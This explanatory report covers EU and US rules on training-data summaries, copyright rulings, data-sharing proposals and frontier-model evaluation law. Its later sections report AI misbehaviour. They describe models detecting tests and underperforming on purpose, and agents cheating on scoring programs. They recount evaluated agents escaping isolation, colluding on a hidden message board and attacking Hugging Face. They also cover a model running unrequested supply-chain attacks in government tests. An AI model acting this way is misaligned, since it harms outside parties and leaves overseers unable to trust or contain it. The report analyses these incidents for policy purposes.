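The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) lists four duties: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a policy for complying with copyright law, and a public summary of the training data. Developers of free open-source models are exempt from the first two unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most advanced models. Even a small group that gives its model away must therefore have a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary.

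The Commission published the official form for the summary in July 2025, in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The six-page form has three sections. One identifies the developer and the model and gives the broad types of data. Another lists the data sources under separate headings for public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and other sources. The third covers how the developer handled opt-outs and removed illegal content.

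Developers must name the websites that supplied the most data. The rule refers to the top 10 percent, but MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported that the people who had to apply it found its scope unclear. Developers can give the size of their datasets in broad ranges. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* complained that the Commission had weakened its proposal for exact figures. Open Future is a campaign group that had drafted a rival template, but its criticism of the ranges is fair. A range shows roughly how large a dataset was, but not what share of the training each source supplied.

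California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post information about their training datasets on their own websites, including where the data came from and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. There is no official form. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares this with the state's earlier privacy disclosures, which also had no standard format and which critics called "functionally useless". It also compares EU fines for breaking transparency rules, which can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, with California's civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. The total penalty in California depends on how a court counts violations. However, private parties can enforce the California law through the state's Unfair Competition Law, while the AI Act gives individuals no explicit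 right to sue. Congress could still override the state law.

### How well developers comply

Disclosure was getting worse before these rules took effect. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers rate developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may be due to changes in the index, because the 2025 edition used revised questions and included new companies. The index also covers much more than training data.

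The European rules had little visible effect at first. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five. None came from a major developer, although the duty to publish one had applied for five months. In March, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that had published nothing in the required form.

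The Commission could enforce the duty from 2 August 2026. By early December, the researchers' website, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026), listed 80 summaries, a sixteenfold rise in less than eleven months. They included summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. Some of the rise reflects new models, and developers may have been preparing summaries anyway, but the threat of fines is the most likely reason companies that had ignored the duty began to meet it.

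The summaries vary in quality. The AI Accountability Lab, a group at Trinity College Dublin, had graded 64 of the 80 for transparency and usefulness, using 242 checks. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+, Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+, and Google's for Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C. The best grades went to small developers that publish their models openly. Pleias, a French company, received two A+ grades for one summary, and the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus received an A and an A+. The grades measure how much an outsider can do with a summary, so a D+ doesn't mean that the company broke the law. But the small developers' results undermine the excuse that a good summary is too much work, since they have a tiny fraction of OpenAI's budget.

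The lab also listed 46 models for which it found no summary, though it thought they needed one, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. It calls the list preliminary, and some summaries may exist where nobody has looked. The Act requires developers to publish the summary where people find the model, so a summary that specialists can't find also fails the requirement.

In late August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent formal requests to more than 30 developers that had neither published detailed summaries nor joined its informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). The requests, which come before any formal proceedings, ask for the summaries and for an account of how each company complies with copyright law. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's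 first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, described the Office's approach up to then as very cooperative.

### What a competitor learns from a summary

A start-up with fifteen engineers might want to build its own general-purpose model. It could read a rival's training-data summary in which, unusually, the rival has properly completed every field of the European form.

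| Part of the form | What the start-up learns | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Which types of data the rival used, and roughly how much | The exact amounts and the mix |
| Public datasets | The names of the large ones, which it can often download itself | The rival's cleaned and filtered versions |
| Private datasets | That the rival trained on private material | The material and any right to use it |
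| Crawled websites | Which sites supplied the most data | The pages, and permission where sites now block crawlers |
| User data | Whether the rival trained on its customers' activity | The customers and their records |
| Synthetic data | Whether AI models generated some of the examples | The prompts, and the method for picking good examples |
| Processing | How the rival dealt with opt-outs and illegal content | The software and staff that did the work |

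The start-up gets a list of data sources to look for, which has some value because choosing sources badly wastes training runs. If the list saved it $2 million in crawling and experiments, a generous guess, that would be about 1% of the $140 million to $220 million that MiniMax or Z.ai spent on research compute in a year. It would still need the rest of the money, the chips and the people.

The list could make the start-up's position worse. The owners of the named websites can read it too, and a site that discovers it was one of a leading model's main sources has a reason to block later crawlers or charge them. This effect is likely, though nobody seems to have measured it. If it happens, the rival that crawled early keeps its data, while the start-up has to pay for the same material or do without it.

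The form can still do its job. The Act says the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests exercise their rights, and that it should be comprehensive in scope "instead of technically detailed". Open Future persuaded the Commission to count fair competition among those interests. But a summary detailed enough for a rival to copy the training recipe would reveal the developer's trade secrets, and the Commission expressly balances disclosure against confidentiality in its notice.

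### Copyright rulings and the price of lawful data

Whether the start-up can use the sites on its list depends on copyright law, which American courts are still working out. In June 2025, in a suit by authors against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, and so was scanning printed books the company had bought. But Anthropic had saved more than seven million pirated books to a "central library", as The Indian Express reported in *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026), and Alsup held that this violated the authors' rights.

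Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to the Associated Press, in *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026), the deal covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them. The court awarded the lawyers $101.6 million, which leaves roughly $2,900 per book if the rest is divided evenly. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that the settlement releases Anthropic only from claims about its conduct up to 25 August 2025 and doesn't cover what its models write.

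The sum is the largest known copyright recovery, but Anthropic can afford it. It equals about two weeks of the company's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. For a smaller rival the size of MiniMax, it would equal seven to eleven years of spending on research compute, enough to put the company out of business.

Alsup's ruling also favours newcomers in one way. If buying a printed book and scanning it is enough, anyone can build a lawful library without negotiating with a publisher, and few other sources of good training text are as open. At $10 for a second-hand copy, 482,000 books would cost under $5 million before scanning.

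Two days later another Californian judge, Vince Chhabria, reached a similar result for different reasons, but his ruling was much less favourable to developers. Thirteen authors had sued Meta over its Llama models, and he ruled for Meta because they offered no meaningful evidence that AI-written books would flood the market for theirs. He added that such copying will often be illegal and that companies will generally need to pay. If other judges follow him, developers will have to license books instead of training on cheaply acquired copies.

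The first American appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use went against a small developer. ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. According to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), Thomson Reuters refused ROSS a licence, so ROSS trained its tool on memos that a third party had prepared from Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of points of law. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that this wasn't fair use.

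The court weighed the four factors in the American statute, and three counted against ROSS. The first was the purpose of the copying, because ROSS used the headnotes to build a substitute for the service they came from. The second was the amount it took, since it could have trained on the judges' opinions, which are free. The third was the harm to the market, including a growing market for licensing headnotes as training data. Only the factual nature of the headnotes counted in its favour. The court noted that ROSS's tool returned existing passages and didn't write new text, so the ruling leaves the cases about chatbots undecided.

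ROSS had already closed its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, according to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026). OpenAI, by contrast, is still fighting consolidated cases in New York and asked the court in September 2026 to rule that training its models was fair use.

The EU's copyright exception for text and data mining permits copying unless the owner has opted out. In November 2026 an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice considered how this applies to AI, in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He treated the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing suggested that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles, but he examined them anyway. In his view, training involves copying protected works, but the copying neither conflicts with their normal exploitation nor unreasonably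 harms their owners. If the Court agrees, which it doesn't have to, developers could rely on the exception wherever the owner hasn't opted out.

Opt-outs can favour developers that collected data before sites adopted them. *Unlocking AI for All* (Frazier, 2024) argues that OpenAI gathered data by methods that would now fail or carry more legal risk, because sites have added blocks and owners are more willing to sue. A developer that copied a forum in 2020 may still have its copy, while a newcomer in 2026 finds the forum blocked or its data for sale. Radsch found that licences such as Reddit's are rarely exclusive, but a newcomer has to pay for them from a much smaller budget.

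So copyright enforcement can be fair to authors and still reduce competition. How much it does so depends mostly on the form of payment. A flat fee of $60 million is a far greater burden for a start-up than for Google. A fee that rises with revenue would avoid this, and Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar make such a fee central to their proposal for a data trust, discussed below.

### What the rules are good for

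Provenance rules give creators something to bargain with. Longpre and colleagues report that artists want compensation, control and credit, but an artist can't obtain any of these if she doesn't know that a company used her work. In an American copyright case, the owner has to show that the defendant had access to the work. A published summary of training data that names her publisher's website would help her show this, but it doesn't list individual works, so she would still need the developer's own records.

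Existing incentives discourage such lists, because a developer that publishes its sources gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. Longpre and colleagues suggest a safe harbour that would give some legal protection to developers that disclose their sources. The Commission's 2026 consultation includes the opposite approach, a rebuttable presumption under which a court would assume that a developer that hadn't met its transparency duties had used the claimant's work, unless the developer proved otherwise. Slaughter and May note that the Commission has not said which options it prefers.

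Either change would make disclosure safer for developers. The presumption seems more likely to work on the largest developers, because it would make vague disclosure expensive. It would be hard on a small developer with poor records, which might not have used the claimant's work but be unable to prove it.

Records also help to trace dangerous data. LAION-5B was among the most widely used image collections for training until investigators reported thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it and Hugging Face stopped hosting it. Anyone could inspect LAION-5B because it was public. The same images in a private dataset would go unnoticed behind a two-line description. A summary wouldn't have exposed them, but it could identify which models had trained on the collection once someone else had found the images.

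The same applies to poisoned data, examples an attacker plants to teach a model to misbehave. A developer that knows which sources went into which model can work out which models a poisoned website has affected. Sources are worth tracing before training, because methods for removing data from a finished model are unreliable and can damage the model in other ways.

A six-page public form cannot replace the detailed internal records developers need for this kind of work. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a data standard like the one they propose cannot directly address most harms from AI, that a poor one could create a false sense of security, and that an onerous one could burden small developers and so benefit large ones. How such fixed costs affect competition is also a question for rules that don't concern data.

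### Rules that would share the data itself

The argument's second premise, that provenance rules do not redistribute the scarce inputs, is true of every disclosure rule so far. Some proposals go beyond disclosure and would redistribute the data.

The most ambitious is a public data trust. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, propose a national body, run by trustees on behalf of the public, that would control access to the two kinds of data they consider most important: text and images from the internet, and the judgements of human raters. It would work in four steps:

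1. The trust collects data by crawling the web and by taking in user data that people entrust to it.
2. Commercial developers agree to train only on the trust's data, and the trust checks that they do.
3. Legal pressure and other incentives lead developers to use the trust and give up their own crawling.
4. Developers pay a share of their revenue, which goes into funds for artists and others who supply the data or lose work to AI.

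A fee set as a percentage of revenue is much easier for newcomers to afford than a flat fee. At a rate of 2%, for example, a company with revenue of $20 billion would pay $400 million, and a start-up with revenue of $5 million would pay $100,000. A flat $60 million licence would cost the start-up twelve times its revenue.

The third step is the weak point. Any developer can crawl the web, and the leading ones already have copies, so the trust has bargaining power only if the law stops them from using other data. Chan and colleagues accept that this would take substantial political will and that synthetic data could make the trust's collection less necessary. Their case depends on the claim that training the best models would be severely hindered without the commons. That was probably true in 2023, but it is less certain now that so much training takes place in simulated environments.

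A trust that did get control of the data could also require audits or limit how developers release models, which Chan and colleagues count as an advantage. In Seger and colleagues' terms, the trust would democratise profits and governance. It is less clear whether it would democratise development, since it could refuse data to start-ups as well as to OpenAI.

Frazier's proposal for public data banks is more modest. Governments would collect good datasets and open them to small developers and researchers who qualify, without trying to control what anyone else does. Parts of this already exist. The American government publishes more than 300,000 datasets on Data.gov, although it didn't choose them with AI in mind. In Europe, more than 16 countries take part in the Alliance for Language Technologies, which gathers text in the continent's languages. Such a bank could make a real difference for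 a Latvian-language model, for example, because commercial developers have little reason to collect Latvian text.

Frazier leaves open when a start-up becomes too large to qualify for the data bank, whether the bank should take a share of later income, and whether the government or an independent authority should hold the data. He also lists expertise, compute and energy as inputs alongside data, and concedes that the amount of data available may matter less over time. A data bank would remove one of these four obstacles, and probably the smallest one for general English text.

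Private data are a better target, because newcomers can't get them elsewhere. In *Why Data Should Be Shared*, Mayer-Schoenberger (2025) proposes requiring companies to give others access to data they hold. He worries about the same kind of feedback between users and data that Radsch describes at Google. He cites surveys showing that companies never use at least 80% of the data they collect, so others could benefit from much of it at little cost. He prefers mandates to licences because small companies can't afford long negotiations over terms.

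His precedents include a 1950s American antitrust settlement under which the telephone company AT&T let other American firms use its transistor patents for free. Start-ups later designed integrated circuits, and the settlement helped create Silicon Valley. EU rules already require large digital platforms to share some data with smaller competitors. These cases show that compulsory sharing can work without destroying the company that shares. They are less useful for predicting its effect on frontier AI, because a newcomer that received the data for free would still need hundreds of millions of dollars for chips.

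The search queries and conversations that matter most to a chatbot are nearly all about people, which makes them harder to share than the non-personal data Mayer-Schoenberger emphasizes, such as machine readings, which a company can hand over without exposing anyone. Removing names isn't always enough, because a person's searches can identify them. The EU's current data strategy includes "data labs" that would offer pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), according to the Council of the EU. This would help, but each extra protection removes some of the detail that made the records useful for training.

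Who receives the data matters as much as what the data contain. If a mandate gave every company the same access, Google could use its rivals' records as easily as they could use Google's, and it has more chips to train on them. Giving access only to smaller companies, as the European platform rules do, avoids this. The companies that could then benefit most are those already close behind the leaders, with a research budget and a working model but few users. A university with no chips could learn a good deal from search logs about how people use the web, but it couldn't build a frontier model from them.

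## Can evaluation rules make frontier models safe?

Unlike provenance rules, evaluation rules deal with the model itself, and most follow one pattern. A developer writes a safety framework, which is a plan for managing the worst risks from its models. It then tests the models as the plan requires, publishes some of the results and reports serious accidents. The rules differ much more on whether anyone outside the company checks this work and whether anyone can stop a release.

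### What the rules demand

A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing the Code of Practice, a list of commitments that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois resemble one another partly because Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement, on 29 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. The FRONTIER Act is a bill before Congress.

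| Rule | What the developer does | Who checks | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026) | Tests models that pose "systemic risk", reduces the risks, reports serious incidents; signatories also send a report on each model before release | The Commission's AI Office; the Code calls for outside evaluators in most cases | Demand information and access, fine, require safeguards, restrict or withdraw a model |
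| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and auditor laws of 2026 | Publishes a framework, reports incidents, protects whistleblowers | Independent verifiers, once the state has designated them | Fine |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publishes safety information, reports incidents | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Fine |
| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Follows safeguards much like California's and hires an auditor every year | The auditor | Fine |
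| White House accord (September 2026, voluntary) | Sets up internal controls and a board committee, hires an auditor | The auditor; Trump said he would name an overseer | Nothing enforceable |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (proposed) | Publishes a framework, reports incidents, hires an auditor every year; the largest also hire a licensed verifier | The auditor, the verifier and the Commerce Department | Fine, or suspend a model in an emergency |

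The fines are small for companies of this size. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from a privacy professionals' association, contrasted the liability caps in the state laws with the federal proposal's penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which grows with each day the violation lasts. Even $1 million a day is only about 1% of Anthropic's daily spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A developer that ignored several duties at once would pay more, but the rules still depend heavily on publicity and good checking.

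The rules also differ in what outsiders check. Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer has followed its own safeguards. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each model can help someone make nerve agents, and does this with ten easy questions. The auditor can truthfully report that the developer kept its promise. A licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have to judge whether ten easy questions were enough.

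### The FRONTIER Act and the states

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It sorts developers into three tiers by computing power, revenue and spending. All of them would publish a report with each new frontier model. Large developers would also need the framework and the yearly audit, and only "very large" ones would need a verifier.

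In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set terms for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of the clause. If the bill passed as introduced, it would therefore displace most of what the table lists for the three states.

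The argument for replacing state laws with federal ones is uniformity. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, argues that differing state requirements are costly, particularly for smaller businesses. One objection is timing. Large developers would have a year to publish a framework, which SB 53 already requires of them. Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and very large developers would have a year after the first licence to hire one. Even if every deadline held, nobody would have to hire a verifier until about eighteen months after the bill became law. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supports the bill but wants Congress to keep the state laws until the federal replacements are ready, according to its statement on Capitol Releases.

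The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that nothing in the bill ties the ban on state rules to the federal duties. If a court struck down the duty to publish safety information, perhaps on free-speech grounds, the states might still be unable to legislate. The post recommends adding a sentence to link the ban to the duties, which seems a simple precaution.

Trahan has since changed her position on the states. On 19 November she published an outline that would replace the ban with "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal one would survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The outline would also widen independent verification, let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, and create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. *November 2026 US Tech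 Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text.

A floor would create its own disputes, because somebody would have to decide whether a state law is "more protective". For example, a state might require audits twice a year but accept weaker auditors.

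The bill had little time left. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, while Trump remains president. At a Washington conference in early December, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah and the head of a privacy group doubted that a comprehensive AI law would pass within a year.

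### From a test to a safety decision

All these rules rest on the assumption that a developer can make a sound decision from a test result. To do so, a developer worried that its model might help criminals shut down hospitals would take roughly the following steps.

It first describes who the attackers are, what skills they have and what harm they could do. The FRONTIER Act sets a minimum size for the harm by defining a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For the harm to count, the model must have provided weapons help that isn't publicly available, carried out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

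The developer can't attack a real hospital, so it needs a proxy task, such as breaking into a simulated hospital network. It then tries to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. It gives the model suitable software tools, plenty of time and many attempts, and may switch off the filters that normally make the model refuse. A determined criminal would try all these things, so testers who skip this step may underestimate what the model can do.

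The developer compares the result with a threshold, such as success in half of all break-in attempts, preferably one it chose in advance. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as better filters or staged access. Finally, someone has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Even if a model fails all 20 attempts at the proxy task, its true success rate could be as high as 14%, because a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 attempts without a success, which takes a lot of computing time if each attempt lasts many hours. The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. If a filter catches 99% of dangerous requests and an attacker tries 300 different wordings, at least one will get through about 95% of the time. This assumes that the wordings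 succeed or fail independently, which real attempts usually don't, and a developer can close the attacker's account before the 300th try. Still, a filter that catches 99% of dangerous requests may not be enough by itself.

The last judgement would depend heavily on the verifier's opinion, because no test gives a reliable probability for a disaster that has never happened. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would ask whether safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. If a model had a 1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs $10 billion, the average loss would be $100 million a year, which the benefits of a popular model could easily exceed. If verifiers compared risks and benefits this way, developers could accept more danger from more useful models, even though the people in danger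 may not be the ones who benefit. The bill doesn't require this calculation, and the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for verifiers' assessments.

### Tests that are too easy

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do has already reached the limit of what it can reliably measure. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. It calls this the model's 50% time horizon. In METR's table of January 2026, the time horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In March METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements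 above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The problem is a shortage of tasks that the model fails. To estimate a horizon, METR fits a curve that shows how success falls as tasks get longer, and reads off where it crosses 50%. Suppose that the longest tasks in a suite take people eight hours and a model completes 75% of them, so that it succeeds three times for every failure. If these odds fall in proportion to the length of the task, they reach one to one at 24 hours. If they fall only with the square root of the length, they reach it at 72 hours. The same results are compatible with both answers, and only longer tasks can decide between them. (These numbers are an illustration, not METR's.)

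A test at its ceiling can show that a model has passed a certain level, but not that it is below a higher one. For example, if a company's framework sets a threshold at a month of expert work, a suite that stops at 16 hours gives no evidence that the model is under it.

Longer tasks are expensive to build. Fifty new tasks of 40 hours each, with three people timed on each, would take 6,000 hours of skilled work, or about three years for one full-time employee. A large developer could afford that, but the suite might be out of date soon after it was finished. METR's January table implied that time horizons had doubled about every three months since 2024, though later estimates by other organisations are closer to four months.

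### Models that notice tests and models that cheat

Bengio and colleagues warned that models tend to tell tests apart from real use, which can mislead testers in two ways. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is, and one that deliberately does badly at a dangerous task will seem to lack an ability it has. Running more tests doesn't solve either problem if they all share the feature that gives them away, such as a suspiciously tidy simulated company. Testers can make their tasks more realistic, compare the results with records of real use, or examine the model's internal workings, but none of these methods is certain to work.

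The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. The exception is sensible, because developers would run fewer such tests if they had to report every deception they provoked. But the government would then hear about deception mainly when it happened in ordinary use, where developers are less likely to be looking for it.

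Models can also cheat on tests. A program usually scores the test, and a capable agent may find it easier to influence the score than to do the task. The score then misstates the skill being tested. The cheating may itself be evidence of a more worrying ability, especially when the agent leaves the test environment to do it.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site for sharing models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their cyber abilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

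The evaluation therefore failed to contain the agents, which could communicate with one another and reach a real company outside the test. METR concluded that the agents seemed to want more to understand how the test's scoring program worked than to steal the answers. That conclusion is an interpretation of their behaviour and written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that drove them. But if METR is right, the agents attacked Hugging Face because of the evaluation itself, and nobody had to instruct them to.

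OpenAI was slow to recognise what had happened. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and the press coverage that followed.

This matters for every law that relies on incident reports. The FRONTIER Act would give a developer 72 hours to report a loss of control, counted from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. For OpenAI that period would have begun by 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and expired by 23 July. Better monitoring of the test would have helped where a shorter deadline wouldn't, because OpenAI's delay was in noticing what had happened.

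Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, apparently had this case in mind when she said that week, in a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment. She argued that such incidents shouldn't stay secret. The bill would make them harder to hide from the government, but it does less to prevent them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists what a safety framework must cover, including security for model weights, incident response and decisions about internal use, but the list doesn't mention isolating test environments. The Commerce Department could add this when it writes the minimum requirements, and the July incident is a good reason to do so. Otherwise a law that requires more testing of dangerous abilities could create more chances for an accident.

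The incident also shows why rules that begin at release come too late for some risks. The FRONTIER Act covers companies' internal use of their models better than most of the other rules. Large developers would send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, as SB 53 already requires in California, and verifiers would examine internal use as well as released models. The EU's duties mainly apply to models that companies put on the European market, so a model that never leaves the company may fall outside them.

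### Who can check the developers

Public institutes are the obvious candidates to evaluate frontier models because developers don't pay them, but those in Britain and the United States depend on developers' cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute has no legal right to test a company's model before release. Its American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind voluntarily, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

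CAISI is also small. In June 2026 Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) put its appropriation at $15 million, and proposed $100 million a year along with authority to pay technical experts above the normal government scale. Anthropic spent more than $15 million on compute and infrastructure every four hours in the third quarter of 2026. An institute needs far less money than a developer because it tests models rather than training them. But thorough elicitation requires hundreds of long runs by people who know the latest methods, and developers compete for the same people and chips.

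The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers instead. An applicant for a licence would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods. The verifier would see unredacted records and could interview staff. At least every six months it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so that the developer couldn't edit bad news first. The report would have to disclose any serious limit on the verifier's access. The bill entitles the verifier to "materials, records, personnel, systems", but doesn't specify who supplies the computing time for the verifier's own tests. A verifier that can't run the model at length will have to rely on the developer's results.

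Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers this arrangement to fixing detailed technical standards in law, which would soon be out of date. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praises the competition between verifiers and the government's power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails. The government could do so, for example, if a model the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

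The obvious objection is that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Companies do the same with their financial auditors, and Arthur Andersen's approval of Enron's accounts is the standard example of what can go wrong. A verifier of frontier models would be in a weaker position than an accounting firm, because perhaps only half a dozen companies would be large enough to need one, and losing a single contract could ruin it. Competition could then reward the most lenient verifier at least as much as the best one. The threat of losing its licence discourages leniency, but mostly after something has gone wrong.

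The bill bars compliance auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and an auditor's pay may not depend on the result. It leaves conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to the Commerce Department. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether verifiers were independent and had enough capacity. But the bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over any catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, few organisations might accept the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But it also means a careless verifier could lose its licence without having to pay damages for a catastrophe.

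A simple change would reduce the conflict. The bill already has Commerce collect fees from large developers to pay for a public register. Congress could fund verification the same way, with the government assigning each developer a verifier and paying it from the fees. Developers would still bear the cost, but they couldn't switch verifiers. The government would also need a strong public institute with the expertise to assign verifiers well.

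People also disagree about what auditors should measure. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Schruers said at the December conference that lawmakers should first define what to measure and the standards companies would have to meet. He suggested using bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. His trade group has an interest in slower regulation, but he raises a good question. Financial auditors work with accounting rules that took decades to develop, while verifiers would have to choose their methods in a field where the main time-horizon test reached its limit within a few years.

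### When tests have changed decisions

Despite these weaknesses, testing has had real effects. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. No law forced OpenAI to shelve the release, and the delay gave its competitors an opportunity. The decision is clear evidence against the claim that companies run safety tests only for show.

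Tests also affected how OpenAI released the model before it. On 1 September the company announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber abilities in its safety framework. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. The chain from threat to safeguard worked as intended here, with staged access as the safeguard.

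The UK institute's work let the public see some of what OpenAI's restrictions were for. It tested Astra before release in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches victims through software they trust) on targets outside its assignment, without being asked to. The rate for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026). These figures show how much depends on the filters, not how dangerous the public version is, since that version has its filters on. Outsiders could hardly have learned of the nearly fivefold rise between the two models from a company's own summary.

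The institute published these results on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI may have known the results earlier, and it had already restricted the model's cyber functions. But the public couldn't use the results to object before the release, and the institute couldn't have delayed it if OpenAI had ignored them.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra also came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when the company had strong reasons to be careful. It is weaker evidence of what a company would do if a competitor were about to overtake it and there had been no recent scandal. A company that shelves a public release may still use the model internally.

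### What the power to stop a release adds

The EU has the broadest standing power to act on a test result when the developer won't. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, require safeguards if the evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers would be much harder to use against a company based outside the EU.

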